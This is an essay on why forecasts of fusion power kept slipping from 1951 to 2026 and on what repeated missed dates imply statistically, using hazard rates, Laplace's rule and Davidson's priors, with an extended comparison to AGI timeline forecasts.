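Ernest Rutherford's laboratory reached the first goal in 1933 by firing deuterium nuclei at each other. Only about one in 100 million fused, and Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power this way as "moonshine". The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, reached the second in December 2022. As of August 2026, it was still the only machine to have done so, according to a post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Nobody has reached the third or the fourth.

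The second goal ignores the huge amount of energy that a machine wastes in making laser light or running magnets. John Holdren, a plasma physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, estimates this waste in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), which he updated in January 2026. The table combines his figures with the energy of NIF's lasers. It also covers the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England. JET's figures are average power over six seconds, while NIF's are energy for a single shot.

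| | JET, 2023 | NIF, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the fuel | 35 MW | about 2 MJ |
| Released by fusion | 11.6 MW | 8.6 MJ |
| Electricity this could have made | 7 MW | 5 MJ |
| Electricity the machine used | 500 MW | about 400 MJ |

NIF's fuel released about four times the energy that the lasers delivered, and JET's released a third of what the heaters delivered. In terms of electricity, both machines fell short of breaking even by a factor of 70 or 80. Holdren thinks lasers have much further to go than tokamaks. NIF manages two shots a day at best, and a power plant would need about ten a second. The pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last checked, and they would have to cost a few cents.

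Journalists have sometimes been unclear even about the second goal. In 2013 several outlets celebrated a NIF shot that released more energy than the fuel had absorbed. According to figures quoted in Fumento's *State of the Union* (2017), a sceptical history of the field, the fuel released 14 kilojoules, less than 1% of the 1.8 megajoules the lasers had delivered.

### Forecasts from 1951 to 1980

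Early fusion researchers had good reasons to be optimistic. Physicists had built a nuclear reactor four years after the discovery of fission and developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three years. In 1951 the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned three machines. Model A would heat a plasma to a million degrees, Model B would be larger, and Model C would reach 100 million degrees and serve as a prototype power reactor. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have Model C running within a decade.

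Spitzer had treated the plasma as independent particles that would flow smoothly along the magnetic field, but in the experiments it churned and leaked. Model A reached about half its intended temperature. Model B reached a million degrees but lost its plasma almost at once. Model C never got past a million degrees, a hundredth of the target, and held its heat for about a thousandth of a second.

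In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner. It's hard to say exactly what would have counted. In 1974 a private American company, KMS Fusion, fused fuel with lasers, though it got back far less energy than it used. But Bhabha also said the discovery would solve the world's energy problems for ever, so he presumably meant more than that, in which case he was wrong.

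In January 1958 British researchers announced that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion. Fumento writes that their director, John Cockcroft, was 90% certain of the result. Cockcroft also told reporters that commercial fusion power was about twenty years away. Within months the team withdrew the claim, because a few unusually fast particles had made the plasma look much hotter than it was. When Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declassified their fusion research that year, it became clear that none of them was close.

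The Soviets revived hopes in 1968, when they reported tokamaks that reached 10 million degrees and held their heat for up to 20 thousandths of a second. They were ten times as hot as Model C and held their heat about twenty times as long. Foreign physicists suspected another measuring error, so the Soviets invited a British team, which confirmed the result with a new laser thermometer. By 1972 other countries had 17 tokamaks under construction. American spending on fusion rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, partly because of the 1973 oil embargo.

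Robert Hirsch, who took over the American programme in 1972, wanted to reach the second goal within ten years. His main hope was a very large tokamak at Princeton, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR). It started up in 1982 and set a power record in 1994, when fusion released about 30% as much power as the heaters put in. Congress then cut the fusion budget by $100 million, and the laboratory shut the machine down.

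In 1976, with TFTR under construction, American researchers drew up several schedules for the reactors that should follow it, each with its own budget. The most expensive schedule planned for a demonstration power reactor in 1990, and the cheapest one that still included such a reactor planned for it in 2005. The researchers also considered what would happen if funding stayed level. That option included no plan to build the necessary test reactors, and people in the field came to call it "fusion never".

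In 1980, Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant at the turn of the twenty-first century. But Congress never provided the money the act authorised, and nobody built the plant.

### NIF and ITER

The National Ignition Facility's planners expected to finish it in 2002 for $2.1 billion. It took until 2009 and cost $4 billion. They then aimed to reach ignition, which at NIF means getting more energy out of the fuel than the laser puts in, by 2010, and later by 2012. After both dates had passed, the Department of Energy concluded in a 2016 review that NIF might never reach ignition in its existing form. NIF reached it in 2022 without replacing its laser. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at the laboratory, told Gizmodo for *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that NIF had reached ignition ten times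 by May 2026.

The 1997 design for ITER, an international tokamak under construction in the south of France, was expected to cost $10 billion and be finished in 2008. The United States pulled out in 1998, the remaining partners chose a smaller and cheaper design, and the United States came back. The completion date became 2016. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), first plasma was originally planned for 2018, and in 2016 ITER's council postponed it to 2025.

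The current schedule dates from 2024. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* compares the old start date of 2025 with the new one of 2034. ITER (2024) points out that the 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test of an unfinished machine, and that operation in 2034 will begin with a more complete one. Operation with deuterium and tritium, which ITER needs to reach the second goal, has slipped by four years, from 2035 to 2039. Both nine years and four years are fair measures of ITER's delay, depending on which milestone is used.

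*Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that ITER's planners originally expected to spend €5.9 billion, but by 2016 expected to spend about €20 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution alone would come to €25.8 billion.

Assembly has recently gone well. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the last large component reached the site that autumn. But ITER won't generate any electricity. It is designed to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, and running the machine may take another 300 megawatts of electricity. Even with turbines that turned 40% of its fusion power into electricity, it would produce only 200 megawatts, so a fully successful ITER would still fall short of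 the third goal.

### Has the wait got shorter?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that the forecast wait for fusion never changes and declared it wrong, "technically speaking". They collected statements about the wait from 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They found that the forecast wait had been 19.3 years thirty years earlier, 28.3 years twenty years earlier and 27.8 years ten years earlier, and had since fallen to 17.8 years.

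Adding each wait to the year it refers to gives expected dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. On these figures, the expected date became nearly thirty years later between 1992 and 2012, then stayed the same. That would be an important change, but the figures are too weak to establish it.

The figures for 1992, 2002 and so on are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to all their forecasts of a first demonstration plant, not averages of what people said around those years. Only one of the forecasts dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 report, and the passage quoted from it is that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", which could easily refer to an even older forecast. The 19.3-year figure therefore depends on one ambiguous sentence and the shape of the curve.

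The review also counts the joke as a forecast. At least a dozen of its quotations are versions of the joke, including "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". It also records a 50-year forecast from a description of a book that sets out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues defend this by saying that people who repeat a number probably agree with it, but that seems unlikely when the number is part of a joke.

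This matters most for commercial fusion, where 11 of the 26 figures come from versions of the joke. The number in the joke fell from 50 years in all five versions from 1996 to 2011, to 40 in 2014 and 2015, and to 30 from 2018 onwards. So some of the growing confidence the review found among scientists is only a change in how people tell the joke.

The review changed the meaning of some of the serious forecasts too. In 1989 a committee led by Holdren wrote that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. The review recorded this as 25 to 40 years and used the midpoint, although the committee had set no upper limit.

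The statistics also give the conclusion little support. In straight-line fits, the wait for a first plant falls by 2.5 years per decade and the wait for commercial power by 4.3 years. (One sentence in the article swaps the two slopes, but the next gives them correctly.) Neither trend is statistically significant. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, which means that slopes at least this steep would appear in about one in every five or six data sets even if there were no trend. The fitted curves do pass the usual test for significance, but they are based on the same mixture of forecasts, lower limits and jokes.

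Even if the straight-line trend were real, it wouldn't be very encouraging, because every decade the expected wait for a first plant would fall by only 2.5 years, so the expected date would move 7.5 years later.

Shutaro Takeda, the lead author, is a co-founder and the chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion company, though the article lists only his university post. His role there is a good reason to check an optimistic result, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong. He told Gizmodo in 2026 that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, the same figure as in 2022. He also worried that the public had become too optimistic. In his recent poll of 4,000 people in Japan, about 27% said fusion would first generate electricity within ten years, which was the most common answer.

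### The dates on offer in late 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In 2021 the company planned to have it working in 2025. By August 2026 it was "about 80% complete", according to the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*), and Shankland wrote that it would start operating "in coming months". Its first runs will only test the machine, and the attempt at the second goal will come later. The company designed SPARC to release more than ten times the energy put into the plasma, so it could fall well short of its design and still meet that goal. Its main innovation, a new kind of superconducting magnet, has done well in tests. SPARC won't supply electricity either. The company plans to do that with a later plant called ARC.

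Helion Energy, a startup in Washington State, has made the boldest promises. It first said its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity, the third goal, as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company now aims only at "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Polaris can do that by turning some fusion energy into electricity, even if it consumes more electricity than it produces. Helion said that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, although other fusion developers commonly use the term.

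Helion has also softened its promise to supply Microsoft from a 50-megawatt plant called Orion by 2028. On its website it now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a conference that full power in 2028 would happen "in no universe", and an executive gave 2029 or 2030 as the earliest date. Two plasma physicists questioned the design in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Helion assumes that the fuel's nuclei will stay much hotter than its electrons, but Karl Lackner found that they probably can't in a power plant. Helion replies that its machine recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates allow, and does so before the nuclei have time to cool. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because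 the company shares less of its research than its competitors do. Investors seem undeterred. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

The European Commission published its first fusion strategy on 2 December 2026. It wants rules, finance and an industrial base in place by 2034 so that companies can build commercial plants. Feore notes that this is not a target for generating electricity. The Commission also wants two pilot facilities in the early 2030s, which won't generate electricity either. But in the headline of The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026), the EU is "pledging power plants and pilot facilities by 2034". In 2034 some people will probably count this as another missed deadline, although the Commission never set it.

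Forecasts of when fusion will produce useful electricity vary widely. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs the startup Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that some machine would probably do so within ten years. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), says fusion might be ready for industrial use in the second half of the century. In his Belfer Center notes, Holdren considers a successful commercial reactor unlikely before 2050, though he says he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017.

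### Why the dates slipped

The early forecasts failed mainly because plasma was much harder to control than anyone had expected. Researchers kept finding new instabilities, and the hotter the plasma got, the faster it escaped. "People were calculating these wonderful machines," the physicist Harold Furth said, and then they "didn't work worth a damn." American fusion funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958 while Spitzer's machines were missing their targets, so lack of money can't explain the failures.

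Some of the later advances came by accident, so nobody could have scheduled them. In 1982 West German researchers discovered conditions in which a plasma held its heat much better. Four years later the team at TFTR doubled the machine's confinement time after cleaning its interior unusually thoroughly.

Many people in the field blame a lack of funding instead. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan argues that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history and that budgets roughly followed the price of oil. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre at Columbia University, so he has an interest in the argument, but the timing is consistent with it. Oil prices fell by almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986. American fusion funding peaked at $468.5 million in 1984, and over the next twelve years the government cancelled one planned machine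 after another. It also mothballed a large reactor at Livermore the day after construction ended, and the reactor never ran an experiment.

After that peak, American funding stayed below the level that the 1976 planners had associated with "fusion never". Their 1990 date was conditional on money that never arrived, so it is unfair to count it as a failed forecast. They also forecast that flat funding would never produce a demonstration reactor, and so far they have been right.

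Even the generous budget in the 1976 plan might not have worked. TFTR, the plan's first step, was funded but never reached the second goal, and every later reactor depended on what researchers learned from it. NIF and ITER cost far more than planned and still ran years late. The lack of progress also contributed to the lack of money. By the 1980s governments had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on fusion with little to show for it, which made the programme easy to cut.

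It is harder to prove that people promised early dates to win funding. Helion is the clearest case, since Neuhauser reports that its claims helped it raise $1.5 billion when nearly all its competitors were aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin promised a test reactor within a year, a prototype within five and a working device within ten, but published no supporting data. Fumento found little progress three years later, and the ten years have now passed without a reactor. Holdren warns that such promises could delay fusion by drawing money into designs that can't work.

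But that explanation doesn't fit Spitzer, who had assumed that the work would end if plasma proved hard to confine. It did, but governments continued the work. IFP says private backers would probably have given up, because young technologies usually improve far more quickly. In the seven years after his first experiments in 1894, Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of radio from about 30 feet to 2,100 miles. The power of fission reactors rose from half a watt in 1942 to ten million watts in 1954. Fusion's triple product has improved about as fast as computer chips have, but that is slow for a technology that barely works, because doubling its performance still doesn't make it useful.

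Private investors have since come back, putting €11.5 billion into fusion startups by December 2026, according to a European commissioner quoted by Feore. So if SPARC and its competitors miss their dates by as much as the government programmes did, it will be much harder to blame a shortage of money. The newer projects could still run into trouble after solving the plasma problem, because a power plant also has to breed its own tritium and survive years of radiation that weakens steel. Holdren thinks these problems are not much easier than breaking even.

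## What repeated missed dates do and do not show

For about seventy years, people have predicted that controlled fusion is two or three decades away. Some people who joke about this mean that fusion will never arrive, and others mean only that nobody should believe the next date. How strongly the missed dates support either conclusion depends on the kind of process being forecast.

### A wait that never shrinks

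Promethium-145 is a radioactive isotope with a half-life of a little under 18 years. An atom of it lasts about 25 years on average. If it hasn't decayed after 10 years, or after 70, the average remaining wait is still about 25 years, because its chance of decaying in any given year doesn't change with age. A physicist could give the same 25-year estimate for 70 years and be right each time, although only about one atom in 15 lasts that long.

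The atom's hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant at about 4%. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls such a process memoryless, since the time already spent waiting doesn't affect the time left. If fusion worked like this, with a 5% chance of success each year, a forecast that stayed at 20 years wouldn't be a mistake.

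Spitzer and the American planners of 1976 each laid out a series of machines to build. Like most fusion researchers, they weren't estimating odds. When a forecast is based on a series of steps, the predicted time remaining should shrink as people complete them. If an engineer says that a bridge will take 20 years, and after 10 years of work says 20 again, her original schedule was wrong. If physicists predicted the year a particular atom would decay, and kept postponing the date without changing their theory, people would be right to suspect the theory.

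The comparison is also weak because physicists know promethium's hazard rate from measuring the decay of enormous numbers of identical atoms, whereas we have only one history of attempts to build a fusion reactor.

### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose instead that the chance of success is the same every year but nobody knows what it is. Each year without success is then evidence that the chance is low. Ord assumes at the start that all rates of success between zero and some maximum are equally likely, and shows that the median further wait eventually equals the time already spent. After 30 years without success, the median further wait is about 30 years, and after 70 it is about 70. Ord points out that the wait grows because the observer's estimate changes, while the process itself stays the same.

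Peter Turchi, who has worked in plasma physics for 60 years, recalled in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that the reactor was forecast to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. By 2022 he thought a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away.

The published forecasts fit his memory less well. In those that Takeda and colleagues collected, the predicted wait stayed at roughly 18 to 28 years throughout a period when the research was already 40 to 70 years old. Those figures are shaky, but they suggest forecasters kept predicting a fixed wait when they should have predicted a growing one. A fixed wait makes sense only if the forecaster knows the hazard rate and is certain that the technology can be built.

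The estimated wait for success can grow even while a field is improving. Suppose the yearly chance of success (the hazard rate) rises in proportion to the time researchers have spent, but nobody knows how large it is. Ord's formula then gives a median further wait of about 4 years after 10 years of research, and about 29 years after 70. The estimated wait stops growing only if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age.

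Predicting a duration from age alone can also go badly wrong. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, within that range. But Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, pointed out that by the same rule a woman turning 50 has a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

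According to Caves, learning how old something is rules out the durations it has already exceeded but doesn't change the relative chances of the longer ones. Gott's rule therefore works only for someone with no idea of the time scale, and people who follow fusion have some idea. They know, for example, that ITER won't run on deuterium and tritium before 2039.

### A share of probability on "never"

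So far, every calculation has assumed that success comes eventually. Suppose instead that you start 80% sure that a technology is feasible, with a 20% chance that it never arrives, and then 70 years pass without it.

If you know that a feasible technology of this kind takes 20 years on average, with a constant hazard rate, the chance that it would still be missing after 70 years is e^(−70/20), or about 3%. The probability that it is feasible falls to

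0.80 × 0.03 / (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.20) ≈ 11%

If you don't know the rate, you have to average over many possible ones. One reasonable way of doing this gives a feasible technology a chance of 20/(20 + t) of still being missing after t years. The median wait at the outset is then 20 years. After 70 years the chance is 20/90, or 22%, and the probability that the technology is feasible falls only to

0.80 × 0.22 / (0.80 × 0.22 + 0.20) ≈ 47%

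| After 70 empty years | Known rate | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is feasible | 11% | 47% |
| Further wait if it is feasible | 20 years (mean) | 90 years (median) |
| Probability of success in the next 20 years | 7% | 9% |

Both observers began by giving the technology, if feasible, about a 5% chance of arriving in the first year. They end up so far apart because the observer who knows the rate can explain 70 years without it only by very bad luck or by impossibility. The observer who doesn't know the rate can also suppose that the technology is feasible but slow to arrive, and gives that explanation much of the probability that would otherwise have gone to impossibility.

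Yet they nearly agree about the next 20 years. One thinks the technology is probably impossible but would come fairly soon if it were possible, while the other thinks it could easily be possible but is probably a long way off. Someone planning only for the next two decades can largely ignore their disagreement about feasibility.

For fusion, the starting figure of 80% leaves out the best evidence, which is that stars run on fusion and NIF has reached ignition. These facts are direct evidence of feasibility, and they hold however many years pass without success. They don't show that a plant could sell electricity at a price people will pay, so "never" remains a serious possibility for commercial fusion.

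Failure can even raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives an example in which there is an 80% chance that a letter is in your desk, with each of eight drawers equally likely to hold it. After you have searched four drawers without finding it, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. After seven drawers, both are 33%. People find this hard. In the paper's first experiment, which involved 61 students, nobody who got the numerical version of the desk problem solved it.

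If researchers were working through a short list of reactor designs, they could reasonably become more hopeful about the next design and less hopeful about fusion as a whole with each failure. But this holds only if they rule out each failed design permanently. Falk and colleagues also found that when a searcher may open the same drawer again, the chance of success on the next try and the chance of ever succeeding both fall. Fusion is probably closer to that case, since a stronger magnet or a cleaner wall can rescue a design that had seemed hopeless.

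Continued government funding is also weak evidence about whether the search will succeed. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) modelled a researcher who chooses which projects to fund in each period, when at most one of them can work. They proved that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so.

### Laplace's rule

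The rule that Yudkowsky applied to a biased coin comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, and it can also give the probability of success after a run of failures. Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls, where every proportion is equally likely at first. If you draw n balls, putting each one back, and all of them are white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2).

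If each year is a draw and success is a black ball, then after 70 years without success, the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of failing for another 20 years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91, which simplifies to 71/91, or 78%. The chance of success within 20 years is therefore about 22%.

The answer depends on what counts as a draw. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One counts the decade as a single draw and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67%. The other counts ten yearly draws and gets 52%. To avoid this discrepancy, they recommend a formula in which the chance of t more empty years after T empty years is 1/(1 + t/T). After 70 empty years, the formula again gives a 22% chance of success in the next 20, because the choice of unit matters little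 after so many draws.

Setting T to 20 in their formula gives 20/(20 + t), the formula for the unknown rate in the feasibility example. Someone who uses it on the first day of a project is as pessimistic as someone who started with Laplace's assumptions and has already seen 20 years of failure.

Laplace's rule is far more optimistic than that. It gives success a 50% chance before the first draw, when n is zero. Tom Davidson's post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies it to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003. The rule gives the building a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

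### Davidson's refinement

Davidson (2021) had already proposed a fix in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report on AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In his method, the user chooses the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n years without success, the chance in the next year is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2.

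His preferred value of N was 300, which gives about a 25% chance of success within a century. By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. That lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364 and made the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. For a technology that has gone 70 years without success, using N = 300 instead of Laplace's rule lowers the chance of success in the next 20 years from 22% to about 5%.

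The result also depends on when you start counting. Davidson gives three reasons for other start dates: computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable in about 2000, philosophers began trying to reduce reasoning to symbols in about 1650, and people have wanted to automate their work since society began. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2020.

| First-year chance | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
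|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

In the bottom row, the start date hardly matters unless it is set in ancient times, because someone who always expected a long wait learns little from a few more decades without the event. It matters far more under Laplace's rule, which gives 43% with a start date of 2000 and 7% with 1800.

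The last column is misleading because it gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. Davidson tried weighting the earlier years by world population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the 0.22% in the middle row rises to about 3%.

He also tried starting with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. After 64 years without AGI, that rises only slightly, to 23%, for someone whose first-year chance of AGI was 1/300, but to 52% for someone who started at 1/20 and 67% for someone who started at 1/10. The sooner people expected AGI, the more reason they now have to conclude that it will never come.

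Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar point about AI in 2012, in a passage quoted in an online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, there would be only a 0.3% chance of 56 years in a row without it. If the annual chance were 1% or one in a million, 56 years without AI would not be surprising. A long run of failure therefore rules out high annual chances but can barely distinguish a wait of two centuries from one of two million years.

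Critics have objected to treating years as draws. One reader, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's model, called it useless because nothing in AI research is a clear-cut "first trial". Another common complaint is that research builds on earlier research, so later years should have a better chance of success than early ones. Davidson tested this with models in which researchers have to complete several pieces of AGI, sometimes in a fixed order. In these models, the yearly chance starts near zero, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. When he gave them the same chance of success within the first century as his simple model, their estimates were within a factor of about two of the simple model's after a few decades.

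That is a fair answer as long as nobody can see how many pieces are left. Davidson ignored all evidence about how good AI had become, because he wanted a starting point that people could add it to. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. But counting the years without AGI gives the same weight to 1974 as to 2026, when AI did a quarter of one leading company's research with only high-level supervision. The evidence he left out now matters far more than the count.

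### Is AI like fusion?

The forum essay *agi is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* compared the two fields' theory, designs and funding rather than their records of missed dates. It argued that fusion had fully understood physical laws, a blueprint that scientists agreed would work, and tens of billions of dollars. AGI had no agreed theory or workable blueprint, and its largest projects cost tens of millions, which people often called too expensive. The essay concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away.

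Commenters disputed most of this. One denied that scientists agreed tokamaks would ever supply practical energy, and said that ITER should be compared with everything AI researchers spent on chips. Another pointed out that straightforward plans often come to nothing. In the 1930s Hitler planned a European railway with rails three metres apart. It needed no dramatic new technology, yet nobody has built it, while people have since landed on the Moon.

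The magazine publisher Michael Shermer applied the fusion joke to AI in his 2012 Scientific American article *In the Year 9595*, writing of the singularity that "we are 10 years away ... and always will be." He distrusted prophets who expect the biggest event in history to happen within their own lifetimes. He thought human-level AI was centuries away, partly because scientists couldn't explain how even a roundworm's nervous system "thinks".

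Shermer's suspicion of convenient dates is sensible, but the date he mocked, Ray Kurzweil's 2045, is still in the future, so it is not a missed date. Shermer's own estimate of "centuries" was also a forecast, based on how little scientists knew about brains. AI has improved enormously since then, and researchers did not have to understand the roundworm's brain first.

Fusion has one advantage over AI in that its physics is known. Physicists can calculate the triple product a reactor needs and discard designs that can't reach it. There is no comparable calculation for AGI. But Spitzer still missed his schedule, even though the target was known.

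Other differences favour AI. Partial success in AI brings in money and gives developers quick feedback. An AI that can do half of a programmer's job is worth paying for, but a power company has no use for a reactor that makes half the electricity it uses. Turchi thinks quick rounds of testing rescued electric rocket engines, and he fears that fusion experiments are too big and expensive for that. He now works for a fusion startup, Compact Fusion Systems, and sees more hope in smaller, cheaper machines.

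Investment in fusion and AI has also moved in opposite directions for long periods. World of Weird Things partly blames fusion's delays on a "shoestring budget", but AI companies can't blame delays on a lack of money. Davidson reports that spending on computing power for the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. In 2021 he treated a $100 million training run by 2036 as a conservative assumption, and companies have long since passed that figure.

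With growth like that, calendar years are a poor measure of effort. If the computing power used for AI doubles every year, the latest year uses as much as all the earlier years combined, and most of the "seventy years of failure" involved hardly any effort. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run as a draw. His central estimate for 2036 then rose from 4% to 15%, partly because he used later start dates. Counting 1% increases in total research effort gave 8%.

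Ord's exception also matters here. If exponential investment makes the hazard rate grow exponentially, the expected wait no longer grows with the time already spent. But each advance may need exponentially more investment than the last, as Naam argues, in which case the hazard rate wouldn't rise at all. The rate could also fall if investment stopped growing.

Finally, AI can help to build better AI, whereas a tokamak can't design its successor. How much AI can help is the central dispute about an intelligence explosion, so this difference alone can't settle the comparison with fusion. But even a weak feedback loop makes the early decades of AI research, when machines contributed nothing, a worse guide to the next decade.

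The comparison with fusion is also limited because people disagree about what counts as AGI, whereas an electricity meter will show when a fusion plant works. Optimists can announce AGI early, and doubters can keep saying it is ten years away by changing the definition. Most of the missed dates in AI were for human-level machines, so they are only indirect evidence about whether such machines would then cause an intelligence explosion.

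### Choosing a reference class

Much of this stems from a dispute over which past cases to compare AI with. Doubters can group the singularity with grand promises such as fusion power, space colonies and molecular robots that build anything, few of which have come true on time or at all. Believers can instead compare it to inventions that changed human life, such as farming, antibiotics, mass production and computers.

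The doubter reasonably objects that the believer's list contains inventions, when the question is about predictions. It is easy to believe in penicillin after its discovery. A fair list would include everything people seriously predicted, whether or not it happened. A singularity can fail to happen in a world that changes a great deal in other ways, so it doesn't help believers to reply, as they sometimes do, that people who predicted the world would stay the same have always been wrong, though this is true.

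The doubter's list has a similar fault. Fusion and space colonies come to mind because they are late. Electricity and synthetic fertiliser brought the kind of abundance that people had once only promised, so doubters tend to leave them off the list.

Davidson worked out a first-year chance from each of several reference classes. The last column below shows what his formula gives for each chance, starting in 1956.

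| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, conservative | 1/300 | 4% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 8% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the ambitious goals the most relevant class and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. His evidence for the ambitious goals was a list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes can't show how often such efforts fail, which he allowed for in the conservative figure. He used the class of transforming inventions, which contains perhaps two examples, to put a number on the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. He called all of these arguments weak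 and said that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

Even so, the estimates from these classes differ less than the views of the people who argue about them. They range from 4% to 12%, so none comes close to ruling out AGI by 2036 or makes it likely without further evidence. Someone could get a figure near zero or near certainty only by picking a class for the answer it gives or by relying on evidence about AI itself. Averaging the results from several classes, as Davidson recommends, at least makes it harder to pick a convenient class unnoticed.

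### What the misses count against

Missed dates can be evidence against both a technology and the people who forecast it. Suppose forecasters announce three deadlines, each 20 years after the last, and call each one 80% likely. If 80% were correct, the chance of missing all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the true chance of meeting each deadline were only 20%, the chance of missing all three would be 0.8³, or 51%. Three misses are therefore 64 times as likely if the forecasters are this overconfident.

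If a technology is feasible but its rate of arrival is unknown, the chance that it would still be missing after those 60 years is 20/80, or 25%. If it is impossible, the chance is 100%, so the same three misses are only four times as likely as they would be if it were feasible. Even with a known average wait of 20 years, the ratio would be about 20. The exact numbers depend on how confident the forecasters were, and three misses by someone who gave each date a 50% chance would show very little about the forecaster. But fusion's early forecasters were more confident than that, and their missed dates count against their method more than against fusion.

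A fourth date from the same people, reached in the same way, deserves little weight. That doesn't mean the event will come later than they say, because a bad method can give a date that is too early or too late. To make a new fusion date credible, physicists have to show what they now do differently, such as using magnets that have already passed their tests. The same goes for anyone who offers a date for an intelligence explosion, and for sceptics such as Shermer who say human-level AI is centuries away.

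The joke that a technology will always be thirty years away has been wrong before. Turchi remembers people telling it about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

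## How good long-range technology forecasts have been, and how AI forecasts compare

People have also made the opposite mistake, putting an invention decades away just before it arrived. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years. They flew two years later, and Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had distrusted himself ever since. Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark in 1933, nine years before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum essay that quotes both men, criticizes scientists for saying the future is very hard to predict and then confidently putting some difficult technology more than fifty years away. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should allow for it coming early as well as late.

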